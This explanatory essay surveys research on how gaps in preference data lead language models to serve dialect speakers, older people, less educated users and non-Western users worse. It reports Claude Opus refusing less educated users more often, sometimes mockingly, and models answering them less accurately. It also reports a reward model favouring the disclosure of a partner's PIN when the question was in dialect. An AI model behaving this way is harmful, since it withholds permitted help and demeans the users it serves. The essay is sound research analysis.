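Leaving people out of the data can cause two harms. One is that a model performs tasks worse for them, for instance by misreading a question in an unfamiliar dialect. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) calls this a quality-of-service harm and traces it to every stage of data collection, including preference data, because native English speakers from wealthy Western countries tend to supply too much of the material. The other harm is that a model works as well for these users as for others but expresses opinions they reject or addresses them in a way they dislike.

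A developer can correct a factual error, such as a wrong medicine dose, without knowing what the omitted users prefer, because it is an error no matter who asks. To correct a model's opinions or manner, the developer has to ask those users, who may disagree with one another.

### Missing prompts, responses and raters

Suppose the user whose father drives at night lives in a village without buses, and nobody else in the family drives. The offer of lifts after dark in Response A would be useless. Gaps in the preference data could leave this user and others poorly served in several ways.

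| What is missing | How a model could perform tasks worse | How its opinions or manner could suit people less |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | The reward model has seen few questions in a group's dialect or about its circumstances, so its scores there are unreliable | Training rarely touches the topics a group raises, so the model keeps the views and manner it started with |
| Responses | No candidate offers a plan that works without a bus or a second driver | No candidate expresses the group's view, so no rater can choose it |
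| Raters | Nobody notices that the advice is useless or unsafe in a village | Other people's tastes decide every comparison |

Preference data can leave users out through its responses, its raters or its criteria, and fixing one of these does not fix the others. Raters from a village without buses cannot choose a workable plan if every candidate response assumes a bus. If one response does offer a workable plan, raters from a city may still pass it over because it is longer.

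Recruiting the missing raters may also change a model less than expected. Suppose 70% of younger raters choose A, while 80% of raters aged 65 or over choose B. With no older raters, A gets 70% of the votes. If older raters make up a fifth of the pool, A still gets 60%. With β = 0.1 and a starting model that gives the two responses equally often, the trained model gives A 99.98% of the time without the older raters and 98.3% of the time with them. Older users would still almost always get the response most of them don't prefer, unless the developer also changed the aggregation rule, for example by training for the worst-off group.

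### Dialects and countries

*Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024) was an early attempt to find out when in training these harms arise. It compared nine models at successive stages: two base models (Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B), three versions after supervised fine-tuning, and four finished chat models.

The dialect experiments used transcripts of pairs of people from the United States, India and Nigeria playing a guessing game in English, in which one player gives hints about a secret word without using certain forbidden words. The model reads the conversation up to just before the correct guess and has to name the word. Both base models did badly in every dialect, with about 5% correct for Llama and 8% for Mistral. The table shows how many percentage points two kinds of supervised fine-tuning added to Mistral's accuracy.

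| Fine-tuned version | US English | Nigerian English | Indian English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral SFT | +29.3 | +20.3 | +15.2 |
| OpenChat | +36.3 | +27.9 | +20.3 |

Speakers of all three kinds of English gained, but Americans gained most. Across the models, the gap between dialects rose from about 1% before this training to as much as 17.1% after it. The preference training that followed had a much smaller effect. It significantly improved accuracy on US English in one model, Zephyr, and made no significant difference in another, Starling.

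The study is only indirect evidence about human raters, because most of the gap arose before preference training and GPT-4 supplied the preferences for three of the four chat models. The fourth, Llama 2 Chat, learned from human ratings, but Meta has not released the version from before preference training, so Ryan and colleagues could not separate the effects of preference training from those of the earlier stage.

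Fine-tuning may not have created the whole gap. A model that finds the word 8% of the time can barely play the game, so a difference between dialects would be hard to see. By teaching the models to play, fine-tuning may have exposed a weakness from their earlier training.

The models' opinions also shifted. Ryan and colleagues measured how closely each model's answers to 245 survey questions matched those of participants in each of seven countries. Llama 2 was 2.5 points closer to Nigerians than to Americans, but Llama 2 Chat was 3.5 points closer to Americans. Llama 2 was already closer to Americans than to Jordanians (by 0.3 points) and Chinese respondents (by 1.4), and in Llama 2 Chat those gaps grew to 4.5 and 3.1 points. The other models showed similar trends. Agreement with Germans and Australians did not change significantly relative to agreement with Americans.

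However, a bias in a reward model does not always reach the language model trained with it. Ryan and colleagues gave Starling's reward model 554 questions from Reddit, such as which country has the best flag, and filled in the answer with each of 181 countries. It scored the United States above 99.4% of the others, and its ranking closely matched Americans' opinions of foreign countries in Gallup polls. Yet the language model trained with it ranked countries much as other models built on Mistral did. Ryan and colleagues suggest that such questions hardly came up during preference training, so the reward had no chance to change the answers. The lack of these prompts may therefore have protected users from the reward model's bias.

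### Opinions before and after feedback

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, had earlier made a similar comparison within the United States. They gave nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research surveys, recorded the probability that each model assigned to each answer, and compared the results with the answers of 60 demographic groups. Their score was

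similarity = 1 − distance / (N − 1)

N is the number of possible answers on the scale. For example, N is four for a scale that runs from "a great deal" to "not at all" in four steps. The distance is the smallest average number of places the model's answers would have to move along the scale to match the group's distribution of answers. The score is 1 when the two distributions are identical.

The table compares davinci, an OpenAI base model, with text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with human feedback.

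| Group | davinci | text-davinci-003 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 | −0.111 |
| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.711 | −0.057 |
| Income below $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 | −0.109 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 | −0.069 |

Santurkar and colleagues describe a shift towards liberal, educated and wealthy people, but the scores show only a relative shift. The model trained with feedback matched all four groups less well than the base model did, though the decline was smaller for liberals and high earners.

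Part of the fall came from text-davinci-003 putting more than 99% of the probability on one answer to most questions. Suppose 70% of a group say yes to a question and 30% no. A model that always says yes scores 0.7, while one that says yes half the time scores 0.8, even though the first always gives the majority's view. When Santurkar and colleagues compared text-davinci-003 only with each group's most common answers on contentious topics, it matched liberals and moderates well, but a liberal user with an unusual opinion would still have been poorly represented.

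The groups that OpenAI's models favoured resemble the InstructGPT raters, who were mostly young and had degrees. Santurkar and colleagues warn that this does not show that the raters were the cause, because OpenAI has not disclosed the data or the raters behind its commercial models. The comparison also mixes training stages, since some of the models they count as trained with human feedback had learned from it through supervised fine-tuning. Bhatia and colleagues later measured the stages separately in other models and found that supervised fine-tuning did most to set the models' opinions.

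One result counts against blaming missing raters. Every model was a poor match for people aged 65 or over, widowed people and those who often attend religious services, including base models that had not been trained on ratings. InstructGPT's lack of older raters cannot have caused the mismatch in the base models, though it may have let the mismatch persist after training on ratings.

These models are old, and their multiple-choice answers may differ from what they would write in conversation. But newer models have not become much more varied by default. Zhang and colleagues tested 21 models, and their English replies covered only 41% of human preference scores.

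### Reward models and African American Language

Reward models learn from raters' preferences more directly than finished chatbots do. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models on African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar and pronunciation that Black people speak in the United States and Canada. Other papers call it African American English.

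The researchers started with 1,843 prompts from RewardBench, a test in which each prompt comes with a better and a worse response. They used software rules to translate the prompts and both responses from mainstream American English. All 17 reward models then picked the better response less often, by four percentage points on average and seven at most. The drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. One reward model favoured a refusal when a user asked for a partner's iPhone PIN in mainstream English, but favoured the reply "1234" when the question became "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

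Besides this loss of performance, Mire and colleagues tested whether reward models give lower scores to the dialect itself, and found mixed evidence. All 17 models scored a response translated into the dialect lower than the same response in mainstream English. But on 2,365 pairs of texts written by people, six scored the mainstream version significantly higher and nine scored the African American version higher.

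The translations may explain much of the difference. The rules produced strange spellings such as "uploat" and "divusity", which the reward models may have been penalising. Linguistics students who spoke the dialect had rated the naturalness of similar translations at about three out of five. The human-written texts have a different weakness. Most were tweets and none came with a prompt, so they looked little like the responses that reward models are trained to score.

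When the prompt was in African American Language, all 17 reward models scored a reply in mainstream English above a reply in the same dialect as the prompt. It is unclear whether speakers of the dialect would object to this. Mire and colleagues cite a study by Finch and colleagues in which speakers rated a chatbot that used African American Language as less trustworthy and less suited to its role than one that used standard English. A speaker may want a chatbot to understand the dialect without wanting it to imitate it.

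To investigate the cause, Mire and colleagues used a classifier to estimate how much African American Language the reward models' public training data contained. On a scale from 0 to 1, the training data for each model averaged between 0.05 and 0.08, compared with 0.39 for the human-written texts in the dialect. They call this scarcity a plausible and partial explanation, but they did not test it by training a reward model on data containing more of the dialect.

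### Dialects in current models

The gap in performance persists in recent models. Yang (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, gave models including GPT-5.5 the same reasoning problems in standard American English and African American English, and every model family did worse on the problems in African American English. In nine smaller open models, the dialect lowered accuracy by about 3.1 percentage points, while typing errors and translation into other languages lowered it by only 0.04 to 1.23 points.

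Yang's results for reward models complicate those of Mire and colleagues. Yang had ten reward models score the same correct answer to a question written in each dialect. Most models' scores differed significantly between dialects, but the differences were small and their direction depended on the task. On average, answers to algorithm problems scored higher when the question was in standard English, and answers to logic and planning problems scored higher when it was in African American English. The two studies' results may differ because Yang translated only the questions. Mire and colleagues also translated the responses, and odd spellings in a response could lower its score.

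Some of the gap already exists in base models, before anyone rates their responses. Yang measured how well nine base models predicted each text, and their average error per token (a word or piece of a word) was about 0.56 higher for African American English than for the standard version. This means they typically gave each token only about 57% of the probability they gave tokens in the standard version. Splitting words into single characters removes any disadvantage from how models divide up unfamiliar spellings, but it did not consistently narrow the gap in accuracy. Yang trained no models, so the study cannot show how much each stage of training contributes.

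*Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) reports larger drops, mostly in small or older models. On questions that a model had answered correctly in standard English, accuracy fell by 5 to 16 percentage points on one test and 7 to 20 on another when the questions were in Singaporean or African American English. This method exaggerates the effect, because a model that sometimes changes its answer after any rewording can only lose accuracy on questions it first got right. Rewording the same questions in standard English would show how much of the drop comes from the dialect. Average accuracy on the full set of questions, a measure that avoids this problem, also fell.

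Models can also be biased against the people who speak a dialect. In *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026), nine of ten models associated speakers of African American English with more negative adjectives in a scenario about neighbours, and all ten did so in one about roommates. The models came from several parts of the world, which the paper takes as a sign that the bias comes from the web text they all learned from. That is plausible, but the bias could also come from public preference datasets, which developers in different regions may share.

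### Worse answers for users who seem less educated

A model can treat users differently even when they ask the same question. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) tested GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3 8B on 1,817 multiple-choice questions, each preceded by a short biography of an imaginary user. The biographies differed in the user's education, fluency in English and country.

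All three models gave fewer correct answers on TruthfulQA when the biography described someone with little education or a non-native speaker. On science exam questions, Claude Opus did significantly worse for less educated users, while GPT-4's drop was too small to be significant. Accuracy dropped most for users who were both less educated and non-native speakers.

Claude Opus also refused to answer these users almost 11% of the time, compared with 3.6% when it saw no biography. The other two models did not refuse them more often. The researchers read the refusals and judged about 44% of Claude's replies to less educated users to be condescending or mocking, compared with under 1% for highly educated users. Some of these replies imitated broken English. A condescending or mocking refusal does both kinds of harm, since it insults the user and leaves them without an answer.

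Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that the biographies of less educated users were partly caricatures written by a language model. These may have exaggerated the effect. GPT-4 and Llama 3 showed essentially no differences between countries when the biographies were adapted from those of real doctoral students in the United States, Iran and China, though Claude Opus still did worse for Iranians. Few people introduce themselves to an assistant with a biography, but an assistant that remembers past conversations may hold similar information about its users. The models date from 2024, so these rates may not hold for current ones.

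Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest, but did not test, two ways in which preference training might be responsible. Raters who know little about a topic may favour answers that confirm what they already believe, which could teach a model to give less accurate answers to people like them. Or training may discourage a model from answering someone it might mislead. The first explanation requires less educated people to have taken part as raters and judged facts they could not check. In that case the problem would not come from missing raters, and recruiting more less educated people for the same task could make it worse.

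### Isolating preference data as the cause

None of these studies isolates human preference data as the cause of either harm. Ryan and colleagues come closest, because they compared three models immediately before and after preference training. Their comparison shows the effect of that stage as a whole, but it can't separate the effect of the ratings from that of the prompts, the candidate responses or the training method. The ratings also came from GPT-4 rather than people. Santurkar and colleagues compared models whose training differed in several ways at once. The other studies tested finished models and reward models.

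An experiment could measure the effect of leaving out a group of users by changing only the preference data. A developer could train one reward model on existing comparisons and another on the same set with a tenth replaced by Nigerian speakers' comparisons of replies to Nigerian English prompts. The developer could then use each reward model to train a copy of the same language model, and ask other Nigerian speakers to test both copies without knowing which was which. Repeating the experiment with non-Nigerian raters' choices on the same Nigerian prompts and replies would separate the effect of missing raters from that of missing prompts.

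### Data in more languages

Ryan and colleagues have the best measurements of what data in other languages adds, though they come from supervised fine-tuning. They tested chat models in nine languages on reading comprehension and on finding the answer to a question in a passage. Although the models were mainly meant for English, their reading comprehension improved in most languages and did not get significantly worse in any.

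On the second test, Tülu improved in six of the nine languages, while Zephyr got significantly worse in six. Their fine-tuning data may explain the difference. Tülu's developers had meant to train it on English, but about 13% of its fine-tuning examples turned out to be in other languages, whereas Zephyr's data were 99.9% English. All four chat models got worse in Bengali, which had only 71 examples among Tülu's 1.3 million and none in Zephyr's data. The models also differed in other ways, so this comparison suggests but doesn't prove that fine-tuning on other languages helped.

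Community Alignment contains preference data in five languages. But Zhang and colleagues ran their training experiments on PRISM's mostly English prompts, so the results don't show how much a Hindi speaker would gain from Hindi ratings.

Translating an existing dataset is cheaper than collecting a new one, but the translation keeps the original users' questions and the original raters' choices. A dataset translated into Hindi could help a reward model process Hindi text, but it could not show what people in India ask about or whether they would have chosen the same responses.

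### Ratings from the group itself

Mire and colleagues cite work by Sap and colleagues showing that people and software are more likely to label tweets in African American Language as offensive. If raters make the same mistake about responses, a reward model can learn to give the dialect lower scores, and more ratings from the same people will reinforce this bias. Speakers of the dialect are better placed to recognise what a text means, which is a reason to recruit them even if they agree with everyone else about what makes a good answer.

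There is still little evidence on whether training a model on a group's ratings benefits that group. Ali and colleagues did not test whether each group preferred the model trained on its own ratings. PRISM-X participants preferred a model trained on their collective ratings, but this does not show whether a group that PRISM had missed would have liked it too.

### Rules written with communities

A small group can have more influence over written rules than over the result of a vote. In *STELA*, Bergman, Marchal and colleagues (2024) drew up rules for chatbots from the views of people in four groups in the United States: women, African Americans, Latinos and Southeast Asians.

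The Google DeepMind researchers first asked experts which kinds of abusive language each group faces. They used the answers to generate conversations in which a chatbot might behave badly, and picked ambiguous examples. Then 44 people discussed the examples in eight 90-minute online focus groups, each with members of a single community. The researchers turned the participants' objections and suggestions into 38 rules, and outside experts checked that the rules matched what people had said.

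In one example, a software engineer from a rural part of Southeast Asia asks about a scholarship, and the chatbot tells him he no longer counts as underprivileged. A participant said the chatbot should have admitted that it could not tell and referred him to someone who could. Asking people to choose between two confident answers would not reveal this preference.

The researchers sorted the rules by subject and compared them with rules that developers had published for three other models. The table shows the share of each set that concerned four of the ten subjects.

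| Subject | Claude | Sparrow | Llama 2 | STELA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding harm | 30% | 38% | 73% | 11% |
| Impartiality | 0% | 4% | 0% | 21% |
| Helpfulness | 5% | 17% | 7% | 19% |
| Intellectual humility | 5% | 4% | 0% | 13% |

The researchers had removed the most toxic conversations before anyone saw them, so participants had less reason to ask for rules against toxic content. Their requests therefore don't show that they cared less about harm. The stronger finding is that participants wanted answers that cite sources, explain context and avoid assumptions about the user, qualities that the developers' rules mostly neglected.

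Bergman and colleagues did not train a model on these rules, and they say it remains to be seen whether community rules reduce harm better than developers' rules do. The nearest evidence is that Huang and colleagues' model with a public constitution showed lower social bias, but they did not measure this by asking the groups concerned whether the model served them better.

Communities can also help design the tests. *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (2025) describes a project in which community members help create the questions and criteria for evaluating health chatbots. Such tests could show whether the other remedies work for the people they are meant to help, though testing does not improve a model by itself.

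### What inclusion costs and whom it groups together

People targeted by abuse are often the best judges of it, but judging it exposes them to more of it. When the group is small, this burden falls on few people. Suppose a pool of 500 raters includes ten from a minority, and the developer needs 1,000 ratings of insults aimed at that minority. Each rater would give two ratings if the whole pool shared the work, but 100 if only the minority raters did it.

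STELA's participants saw content warnings, could skip any question and received $150 each for two hours. Payments to all 44 totaled $6,600, which is small compared with the contracts Lambert describes for ordinary preference data. But shielding people from the worst material leaves gaps in the data, as it did for Sparrow's rules on stereotypes and insults.

Participation can also benefit the developer more than the participants, and Bergman and colleagues call such participation extractive. Mire and colleagues add that a model which understands African American Language better could make its speakers easier to monitor. They argue that speakers should have a say in whether and how developers use their language, rather than only supplying data.

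Remedies that sort users into groups also carry risks. When Santurkar and colleagues told models to answer as a member of a group, most matched that group's opinions somewhat better, but they still matched some groups better than others. A model can also reduce a group to its most common opinion. When text-davinci-003 expressed liberal views, for example, it gave Joe Biden's presidency 99% approval. Telling a model about a user's background can also make its answers worse, as the user biographies in Poole-Dayan's study showed.

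The categories are crude. Bergman and colleagues describe their four groups as "large and multifaceted", and "Southeast Asian" covers people with many languages and religions. Each group had nine to 12 participants, so a difference between two groups' rules could come from one or two talkative people. People within one category also disagree a great deal, as Zhang and colleagues and Wang and colleagues found.

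Broad categories do less damage when the aim is to improve performance. Speakers of a dialect can disagree about religion, politics and how a chatbot should talk, but all of them benefit if it understands their questions. A user's circumstances are often more useful for giving advice than their identity. The user in the village needs a chatbot that asks whether anyone else can drive, and a developer can collect prompts and responses for such situations without deciding which group the user belongs to.
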